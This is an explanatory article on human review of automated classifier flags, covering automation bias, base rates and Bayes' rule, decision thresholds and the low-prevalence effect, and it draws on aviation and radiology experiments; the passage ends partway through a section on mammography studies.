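# Human review of automated classifier flags: automation bias, reviewers who lack context, and escalation

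## What reviewers of automated flags do, and the terms for their errors

In human review of automated flags, a computer program picks out people, images or messages that may need attention, and a person checks each one before anyone acts on it. Hospitals do this with X-rays, welfare agencies with suspected fraud, police forces with face-recognition matches, and online platforms with posts and chats that may break their rules. There is usually far more material than people could read unaided, and someone can lose an income, an account or their liberty if a decision is wrong.

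Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency tried to detect fraud without human reviewers. Its MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them rarely checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit put the system's error rate at 93 percent. In cases where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were still wrong. The two figures describe different cases, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers contributed, but the reviewers still let through many false accusations.

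### From score to decision

Suppose someone posts a message on a social platform, and the platform runs a classifier that looks for threats of violence. A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually by giving each a number, the *score*. This message gets a score of 0.83. That can be read as an 83 percent chance of a real threat only if someone has checked the classifier's scores against what actually happened. The score is also based only on the information the designers chose to give the classifier, which may be just the text of the message.

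The platform has chosen a *threshold*, the score above which a message goes to a human reviewer. With the threshold at 0.80, this message becomes a *flag*, a case the classifier has marked for review. Moving the threshold changes which messages people review, but it doesn't change the scores or make the classifier better at telling threats from jokes. A lower threshold flags more real threats and more harmless messages.

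The *reviewer* opens the flag, examines it, and confirms or rejects it. A decision that departs from the machine's output is an *override*. By overriding, a reviewer can stop a false flag before it hurts anyone. The reviewer cannot find the real threat that scored 0.79, because it never enters the queue. Reviewing flags therefore recovers none of the cases the classifier missed, and it loses more whenever the reviewer rejects a true flag. An organisation that wants to find the missed cases needs another source, such as complaints from users or a sample of the messages that the classifier didn't flag.

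A confirmed flag goes to the *decision authority*, the person or body entitled to act on it, such as the manager who can close an account or the doctor who can order a biopsy. In a small organisation, the reviewer may also be the decision authority. Between the two, a larger organisation may have a *second reading* (a further review of the same case) and an *escalation path* (the written route by which a case moves to people with more information, expertise or authority). The decision authority can decline to act on a confirmed flag, or ask for more facts first. It normally can't correct a reviewer's wrongful rejection of a flag, because reviewers don't pass rejected flags on. It may also be working from a summary by someone who saw only an excerpt.

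### Right flags, wrong flags and how to count them

Four terms describe a classifier's decision once the truth about a case is known. A true positive is a real threat that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a harmless message that it flags. A false negative is a real threat that it misses, and a true negative is a harmless message that it leaves unflagged. The same terms apply to a reviewer's verdicts. Reducing false negatives tends to increase false positives. Crootof and colleagues give the example of skin photographs, where a classifier set to catch more cancerous lesions will typically also mark more benign ones.

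*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a classifier catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly marks. To judge how likely a flag is to be correct, a reviewer needs the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of marked cases that are true cases. This is very easy to confuse with sensitivity. If a vendor truthfully claims that a classifier catches nine threats in ten, a reviewer may wrongly conclude that nine flags in ten are threats.

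The two differ because of the *base rate*, the share of true cases in the population that the classifier screens. If real threats are very rare, even a small false positive rate, applied to an enormous number of harmless messages, can fill the queue with false flags. Michigan's 93 percent, read as a share of the accusations, concerns positive predictive value. It doesn't measure how many real frauds MIDAS missed.

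*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. A classifier can rank messages well, giving higher scores to worse ones, even if its scores are useless as probabilities. Reviewers who state their confidence as a number can also be well or badly calibrated.

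### Leaning on the machine, and refusing it

*Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight, relative to other available evidence, than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Following a good classifier most of the time is sensible, and people who do so will sometimes repeat its errors without over-relying on it.

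Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong machine output, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's suggestion to change an unusual surname into a common word. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a writer types "form" for "from", sees no red line and doesn't reread the sentence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka counts two different lapses as commission errors. Some people follow the machine without checking anything else, while others check, find evidence against it and follow it anyway. A single remedy seems unlikely to work for both lapses, since more time to check would not help people who have already checked.

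In a review queue, a reviewer makes a commission error by confirming a mistaken flag because the classifier raised it. The term "omission error" is harder to apply, because the reviewer never sees the unflagged cases. A reviewer can still make one within a flagged conversation, when the classifier highlights one message and the reviewer skips a worse one further down. Omission errors can also happen outside the queue, if staff who used to notice problems themselves stop looking because a program now does it.

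People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a correct output because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and illustrate it with a driver who shrugs off choosing a bad detour but becomes reluctant to use a GPS again after it chooses the same one. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to choose it afterwards, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Those participants were choosing a method for a whole series of forecasts, which isn't quite the same as reviewing a single flag. Still, a reviewer whose queue is mostly false alarms repeatedly sees the classifier err, which is what put the participants off the model.

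A single verdict is not enough to assign any of these labels. A reviewer who confirms a false flag may have deferred to the classifier, or may have misread the message and would have done so without the flag. A reviewer who rejects a true flag may distrust machines or may lack a fact. Calling an error automation bias requires some idea of what similar people do unaided. For this reason, Skitka had students do the same simulated flight tasks with or without an automated aid. Those with the aid missed more of the events that it failed to signal.

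### Where the ideas came from

This worry is older than modern machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, where automatic control had taken over the routine work and left an operator to watch it. Bainbridge pointed out that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be trusted to accept or reject the computer's.

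Much of the paper's detail also applies to flags. Bainbridge argued that operators develop knowledge of a process by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked, so those who only watch will slowly lose it. The early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would not have those skills. A platform whose first reviewers used to find bad posts for themselves may be in a similar position. The classic way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A completed tick-box form may not prove that a review took place, for the same reason. Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer was extra work. At one plant, managers had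 to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. That looks much like algorithm aversion, a term introduced some thirty years later, though Bainbridge tells the story to show how much operators care about their skill.

Plant operators watch displays on which almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge drew on research from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep that up for more than about half an hour. Flag reviewers' screens always have something happening on them, though flags that turn out to be true may be rare. The half-hour limit therefore shouldn't be applied to reviewers as it stands.

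In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, made the problem measurable in a flight simulator and called it automation bias. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described it as errors that people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. This definition treats the bias and the errors as the same thing, whereas Kahn and colleagues treat the bias as a tendency that can lead to errors. The later usage is more convenient because a person can rely too heavily on a classifier for months without harm if the classifier happens to be right.

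Other researchers had meanwhile studied complacency, a slackening of attention to a machine that seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when a person's other tasks compete with the machine for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions cannot prevent it. If that holds for flag review, telling reviewers to be careful will do little to reduce the bias.

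### What the review is for

A person working with a classifier forms a new system with faults of its own. Organisations often add a reviewer on the assumption that the complementary strengths of people and machines will combine, which Crootof and colleagues call a trap. Whether the system works depends on what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving someone's job. The most important roles for flags are catching errors, adding facts that the machine lacks, and providing someone to hold responsible.

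Catching errors means noticing that the classifier is wrong, as when it mistakes a passage from a crime novel for a threat. A reviewer may be able to do this just by reading the flagged text afresh, though it helps to have *technical context*, which is knowledge of how the classifier works, how often it errs, and on what kinds of cases.

Adding facts is a different job, because the classifier's answer may be correct given the information it had. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions will adjust the estimate. Rechecking the program's work would not have revealed the refusal. The doctor has *case context*, facts about the person or event that the classifier did not see. A reviewer who sees only what the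 classifier saw has none to add. A strict checklist makes reviewers more consistent with one another, but it leaves little room for facts that nobody foresaw. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the broader complaint that the study of people at work tends to treat human variability as a liability, even though few of the field's own solutions would work without it.

A reviewer can be responsible for decisions without catching errors or adding information. For example, a senior officer who signs a list of forty confirmed flags at the end of each day would be named on every decision, but would have almost no chance of catching a mistake or knowing anything new about the cases. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". The website AIhub explains that the person absorbs blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force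 of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should stop making scapegoats of the people in them. Conversely, a panel of anonymous reviewers who vote might catch more errors than any one of them would, but leave nobody to answer for the result.

A reviewer's responsibility can be meaningful. In the 1996 work by Mosier and colleagues, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But they had instruments to check it against, while the officer with the list has nothing else to consult. Crootof and colleagues also cite a harsher objection from the scholar Ben Green, that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate without fixing its faults. After a class action over MIDAS, Michigan committed to having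 a person involved in every fraud determination. Reviewed accusations had already been wrong 44 percent of the time, so the value of that commitment depends on what the person is there to do and what information they have.

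## Working out what a flag means and where to set the threshold

Suppose the platform that looks for threats of violence has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who are planning to hurt someone. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, so it flags 90 of the 100 true cases and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless accounts. Of the about 5,090 flags in the reviewer's queue, 90, or 1.8 percent, are true.

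About 98 of every 100 flags are false, even though both error rates seem low, because harmless accounts outnumber true cases by about 10,000 to one.

### The calculation

The general formula for this is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after a piece of evidence has come in. The vertical bar means "given":

P(true | flag) = P(flag | true) × P(true) / [P(flag | true) × P(true) + P(flag | harmless) × P(harmless)]

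= 0.90 × 0.0001 / [0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.9999] ≈ 0.018

The top line is the share of all accounts that are both true cases and flagged, 90 in a million. The bottom is the share that the classifier flags for any reason, 5,090 in a million. The formula is therefore the same division as before, with each number written as a proportion.

Before any flag, the odds that an account is a true case are 1 to 9,999. The classifier is 180 times as likely to flag a true case as a harmless one (0.90 divided by 0.005), so a flag multiplies the odds by 180, to about 1 to 56. Although the flag greatly raises the odds, the person flagged is still very probably innocent.

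A reviewer who confirms 90 percent of the true flags in the queue and 5 percent of the false ones passes on 81 true cases and 250 harmless accounts.

| | All accounts | Flagged | Confirmed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless accounts | 999,900 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Share that are true | 0.01% | 1.8% | 24.5% |

The reviewer cleared 4,750 people who had been wrongly flagged, and a flag the reviewer confirmed had 18 times higher odds of being correct than it had before review. Three in four of the confirmed flags are still false. Of the 100 true cases, the classifier missed ten and the reviewer rejected nine.

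The reviewer's 5 percent rate of wrongly confirming harmless accounts has to be measured on flagged accounts. The 5,000 false flags are the harmless accounts that the classifier scored as most like true cases, such as those full of violent song lyrics or jokes about murdering a boss. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 5 percent of ordinary messages would probably make more mistakes on these.

### How people misread the figures

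Doctors face the same problem whenever a test comes back positive. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5 percent, and asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. The answer is about 2 percent, since testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about 50 false ones. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95 percent.

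David Eddy reported a similar result in 1982, using a problem about mammograms. One percent of the women in the problem have breast cancer, and the test detects about 80 percent of cancers but also gives a positive result for nearly 10 percent of healthy women. Roughly 95 in 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive result at around 75 percent, when the correct answer is under 8 percent.

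Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage rewrote this problem in *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people instead of percentages. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives their version, in which 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer and 80 of those 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them, or 7.8 percent, have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it.

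Presenting figures as natural frequencies instead of probabilities helps quite a lot. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students answered four diagnostic problems correctly 7 percent of the time with probabilities and 45 percent with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the figures for managers were 19.7 and 38.8 percent. Drawing the numbers as a branching tree helps further, and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* found 42 percent correct with natural frequencies in plain text and 60 percent with a tree. People who got the tree version right took about three minutes, compared with ten for those who got the plain probability version right.

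Pooled results are less favorable to natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, gathered 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed the benefit, though it shrank when both versions came with a picture. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, quote averages from the later, full meta-analysis of 4 percent correct with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies. About three in four people therefore still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies. When Weber and colleagues looked at people's working, they found that many had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. They suspect that years of school statistics had taught people to see probabilities as the proper method.

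The experiments suggest that a review team should do the calculation in advance and tell reviewers the result, such as "about 90 of these 5,090 flags are true." But the experiments tested arithmetic, and a reviewer who knows the right percentage may still misjudge an individual message.

### Accuracy, scores and guilt

A vendor could truthfully advertise the example classifier as 99.5 percent accurate, because it sorts 994,990 of the million accounts correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would catch no true cases and still be 99.99 percent accurate. When true cases are this rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how often the classifier leaves harmless people unflagged.

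A more dangerous mistake, and an easy one to make, is to read the false positive rate as the chance that a flagged user is innocent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent users who get flagged, which here is only 0.5 percent. The chance that a flagged user is innocent is 98.2 percent. Weber and colleagues list this confusion among the common errors in such problems, and they warn that faulty reasoning of this general kind can mislead juries weighing DNA evidence.

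Scores cause a separate confusion because they look like probabilities. In the mammography study by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a commercial AI system gave each examination a score from 0 to 100 and flagged those at 40 or above. An earlier study had chosen 40 so that the system would flag healthy women as often as an average radiologist does, not because 40 percent of women with that score had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues nevertheless write the displayed scores with a percent sign, which makes that confusion more likely.

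Even an accurate percentage may not hold where cancer is rarer. The study used 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and 261 of the 276 that the system flagged were cancers, a positive predictive value of 95 percent. In ordinary North American screening, three or four women per 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If the system kept the same error rates there, screening 10,000 women, 40 of them with cancer, would produce about 28 true flags and 394 false ones. The positive predictive value would fall to about 7 percent.

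The platform's scores are far from being probabilities. It flags messages that score above 0.80, so if the scores were calibrated, at least 80 percent of flags would be true. Only 1.8 percent are. A report therefore should not give a score of 0.83 as the chance that the sender is dangerous.

Some tools avoid the problem by only prioritizing content for review. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists a Google service that classifies images and videos and assigns them a review priority. Reviewers can use that priority to decide what to open first, but not whether to report someone.

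### Learning what a score is worth

Reviewers may learn what scores mean with practice. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people recruited online. Each person watched coloured dots move for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence, judged whether the AI was right, and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only way to do well over the 50 rounds was to learn what the confidence figures meant.

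The AI was right half the time in every group, but Li and Steyvers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. In one group the AI was overconfident, and it was best to trust its answer only when its confidence was above 75 percent. In another it was underconfident, and the best cut-off was 25 percent. A third group saw sensible confidence figures, and a fourth saw reversed figures, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

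People quickly learned to adjust for an overconfident or underconfident AI, but a large minority did not learn to adjust for one whose confidence was reversed. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, accuracy rose from 55 to 87 percent with the overconfident AI and from 62 to 88 percent with the underconfident one, about as high as with the sensible confidence figures (86 percent). Accuracy with reversed confidence reached only 69 percent. Li and Steyvers classed 44 percent of that group as non-learners because they were right no more than 60 percent of the time in the last 20 rounds. The share was under 15 percent in each of the other groups.

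This is more encouraging about people than about review queues. The confidence figures in the experiment were very informative, and someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97 percent of the time. Half the AI's answers were right, so each person saw plenty of right and wrong answers. But fifty flags from the platform's queue would contain, on average, fewer than one true case. Real reviewers also seldom find out whether they were right, especially about the flags they reject, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

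### Combining a probability with one's own reading

Unlike the people watching dots, radiologists have information of their own to add. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 of them used an AI's probabilities. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. They gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

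By that standard, the AI alone did better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own about 18 percent closer to them, but made them no more accurate on average. The AI's help improved readings when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and made them worse when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4 percent closer to the specialists'.

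To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give evidence the wrong weight:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from one's own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both their own judgement and the AI's evidence, counting only what that evidence adds to what they already know. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own judgement and 0.26 for the AI, so an AI result that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI relative to one's own judgement *automation neglect*.

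Neglect alone could not have made anyone worse, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the truth. The damage came from a second error, treating the AI's estimate as an independent opinion when it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a kind of shadow for which the AI usually gives a probability of 60 percent, but this time it gives 30. On its own, 30 percent looks like a reason for concern because it is higher than most patients get, but given the shadow the radiologist has already seen, it is reassuring. Someone who misses the overlap will raise their estimate when they should lower it.

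Flag reviewers could easily do the same. A reviewer who finds a message menacing and then takes the high score as confirmation may be counting the same words twice, since the classifier based its score on them. The reviewer's factor of 18 in the platform's figures avoids this double counting only because it describes how the reviewer performs on accounts that the classifier has already flagged.

It is hard to say how far the 0.26 carries over. Agarwal and colleagues found large differences between individuals, and 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also reports automation neglect. But habits may change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as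 a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of its positive flags at first and 12 percent by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were good, or they may have stopped checking them, and agreement rates don't show which.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's figure, and few to a radiologist who has. Their calculation weighs diagnostic errors against the cost of radiologists' time, but leaves out the value of having a person who can answer for the decision. That accountability matters more when the output is an accusation.

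### When to act

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do until they also know what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a case is true, C_FP the cost of acting against someone harmless, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a true case. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the case alone goes wrong with probability p and has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

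(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Agarwal and colleagues use the same rule in odds form, which is to act when p / (1 − p) is greater than C_FP / C_FN.

On the platform, a person first reviews the flagged account. If the account is harmless, the review wastes a few minutes of work and exposes someone's private messages to a stranger. If we count that harm as 1 and the harm of missing a real attacker as 200, a flag deserves review when its chance of being true is above 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. A typical flag has a 1.8 percent chance of being true, so it deserves review even though it is almost certainly false.

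Referring someone to the police requires a higher threshold, because a wrongful referral may send armed officers to the door of a teenager who quoted a film. If the harm of a wrongful referral is 50 on the same scale, the ratio is 50 to 200, or 1 to 4, and the threshold is 20 percent. An unreviewed flag is far below that, while a confirmed flag, at 24.5 percent, is just above it. The same evidence can therefore justify opening a file but be far too weak to justify calling the police, and an organisation that uses one threshold for both will get at least one of them badly wrong.

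The formula relies on someone's judgment that a missed attacker is four times as bad as a wrongful referral, and reasonable people will disagree about that. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the platform should refer none of its confirmed flags without more evidence. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 91 percent. C_FN should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If the police could do nothing with a vague message, failing to send it does very little harm, and the threshold for sending it goes up.

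The 24.5 percent figure is also less certain than it looks. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 7 percent of false flags instead of 5, the number of harmless people among the confirmed flags rises from 250 to 350, and the share of true cases drops to 18.8 percent, which is below the threshold for a referral. If the error rate stays at 5 percent but the platform has 50 true cases instead of 100, the share is about 14 percent. Hardly any organisation knows its base rate or its reviewers' error rates precisely enough to rely on a margin of four or five points.

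The 24.5 percent figure is an average over 331 people, some of whom will have named a victim and a date, while others will have written something ugly and vague. The rule applies to each case, so the decision authority should refer the specific cases and hold back the vague ones, even though both arrive marked "confirmed".

### Where the classifier's threshold belongs

Averages can also mislead a platform when it sets the classifier's threshold. Suppose the platform lowers the threshold and now catches 95 true cases, along with 8,000 false flags. About 1.2 percent of all flags are true, still well above the 0.5 percent that justifies a review. But the change added only five true flags and 3,000 false ones, so only 0.17 percent of the extra flags are true. Reviewing them costs more than it is worth by the platform's own valuation. The change would have broken even if it had added 1,000 false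 flags with the five true ones. The platform should lower the threshold only until the share of true cases among the newly added flags falls to 0.5 percent.

Review time also limits how many flags a platform can handle. At five minutes a flag, 5,090 flags take 424 hours. Nearly all of that time goes to harmless accounts, so the number of real attackers barely affects the workload. Doubling the number of attackers would add 90 flags, whereas doubling the false positive rate would add 5,000. If the platform has only half the hours it needs, it can raise the threshold, hire more reviewers or let reviewers hurry. Hurrying is the easiest to overlook, because the official threshold stays the same while the reviewers' error rates change.

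Raising the threshold also keeps more true cases from reviewers when they see only flagged content, as in the internal expert review that OpenAI describes for child sexual abuse material.

### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

The threshold also affects the reviewer's judgement, because it determines how often a flag is a true case. In the platform's queue, about one flag in 57 is. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

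*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. People searching displays for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. They could look at each display for as long as they wanted, as reviewers can with flagged messages, so the targets didn't disappear while their attention wandered.

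Experts also seem to miss more in their own work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Fourteen radiologists read them without knowing which cases had been added, in a stream where about 1 percent of cases had cancer. Later, six of the fourteen read all 100 in one session, where half had cancer. These six missed 12 percent of the cancers, while the radiologists had missed 30 percent of the same cancers in the clinic. Of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the later session.

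The comparison is imperfect because one set of readings took place in a working clinic and the other in a laboratory, where the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on the answer. But people would presumably try harder in the clinic, which makes the higher miss rate there more striking. Evans and colleagues could not have run both sets in the clinic, since radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

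A radiologist may miss more cancers when they are rare without having become worse at seeing them. The usual explanation is that people stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before saying yes. False alarms tend to fall as misses rise. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the false alarm rate was 27 percent in the session where half the cases had cancer and 20 percent in the clinic, although that difference could be chance.

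Some of this caution is correct by Bayes' rule. In a queue where half the flags are true, a message can justify a police referral even if it is somewhat more typical of harmless accounts than of attackers. In the platform's queue, the odds start at 90 to 5,000, so an ambiguous threat is less likely to be real. To reach a 20 percent probability, the reviewer's evidence must be about 14 times as likely to come from a true case as from a false flag. But people's reluctance depends on how rarely they see a true case, and nothing ensures that it also reflects the 200-to-1 weight on missing one. A reviewer who is only deciding whether a second person should look needs much weaker evidence than 14 to 1.

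The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows the same shift from the other direction. It used 758 mammograms from past screening in Stockholm, half of them from women with cancer. The original radiologists had caught 61 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 98 percent of the healthy women. Radiologists in the study caught 81 percent and cleared only 67 percent. Nobody had told them the proportion of cancers, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed that cancer was common and became readier to flag it. The study's radiologists were not the original ones, and they worked without earlier images or patient histories, so prevalence may not account for the whole gap.

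Six weeks later the same radiologists read the cases again, this time with the AI's flags and scores. They caught 75 percent of the cancers and cleared 86 percent of the healthy women. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its output moved the readers back towards flagging fewer women, as they would in that setting. They found 16 cancers that they had missed in the first reading, but missed 39 that they had found.

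An organisation that tests its reviewers on an even mix of true and false flags may therefore learn very little about how they behave in the real queue, and would probably overestimate how many true cases they catch. If the platform's reviewer missed 30 percent of true cases, as the clinic's radiologists did, the reviewer would pass on 63 of them instead of 81. That figure is only an illustration, because mammograms are a poor model for threatening messages, where the difficulty is often in deciding what the words mean rather than in finding them. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also cites the effect outside medicine, in airport security screeners and in drivers watching for hazards, and describes it as stubborn.

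People miss more targets when targets are rare, and attempts to reduce this low prevalence effect tend to increase false alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) falsely told people that they had missed cancers, and those people then missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Signing a pledge reduced misses when people searched for letters, but not when they searched mammograms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets to a simulated screening task helped people find more targets, but in one experiment false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent.

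That is a very bad trade-off for a queue with 5,000 false flags. If the reviewer's false positive rate tripled from 5 to 15 percent, the reviewer would confirm flags against 750 harmless people instead of 250. Even if the reviewer also confirmed all 90 true flags, only 11 percent of the confirmed flags would be true, and the platform would no longer have grounds to send a typical one to the police.

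## How a machine's verdict changes the reviewer's

A reviewer who opens a flag already knows the classifier marked it. Researchers have tested how much that knowledge changes people's answers, first with students and pilots and more recently with doctors.

### Students with a fallible monitor

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simple flight task on a computer. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the monitor was good but could be wrong, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

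The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today (2000), a trade publication, students with the monitor missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the monitor also followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them.

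Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the students without the monitor outperformed those with it, but this is true only for the events on which the monitor failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the monitor did better, according to Skitka's NASA report, which gives fuller scores for what appears to be the same experiment.

| Average correct responses | With the monitor | Without it |
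|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct instruction | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events with no instruction | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. It suggests that students working alone made almost no mistakes on the events where the monitor misled the others.

### When following the machine is reasonable

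The students with the monitor got 88.67 events right. They would have got 88 right by following every instruction without looking at the instruments. They caught between five and six of the monitor's 12 failures but erred on about five of the 88 events it handled correctly, so their own vigilance added less than one correct response in a hundred. Having the monitor still raised their scores by five points.

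Relying on this monitor is fairly sensible for a student who wants a high score and has a joystick to manage, but it is a failure if the student's job is to catch the monitor's mistakes, because students failed to catch two thirds of the wrong instructions. Organisations usually hire flag reviewers to do that job. On the platform that looks for threats, deferring to the classifier wouldn't even produce a good score, since 98 of every 100 flags are false.

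The flight experiment is unusually clean because the gauges were perfect, so any student who followed the monitor against them was giving it too much weight. Threatening messages come with no such gauges, and reviewers would misread some of them even without a flag. The harm that the flag itself does is the difference between two error rates on the same accounts:

bias = P(confirm | harmless account, flag shown) − P(confirm | same account, no flag shown)

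The comparison has to use the same accounts, because the harmless accounts that a classifier flags are harder to judge than ordinary ones. A similar subtraction works for missed events. The students' omission bias was 41 minus 3, or 38 percentage points.

Even reasonable deference to a good machine gives a score above zero on this measure, so a positive score isn't proof that anyone was irrational. But if an organisation added a reviewer to stop the machine's errors, this is the measure it needs, whatever the reason for the score.

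### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

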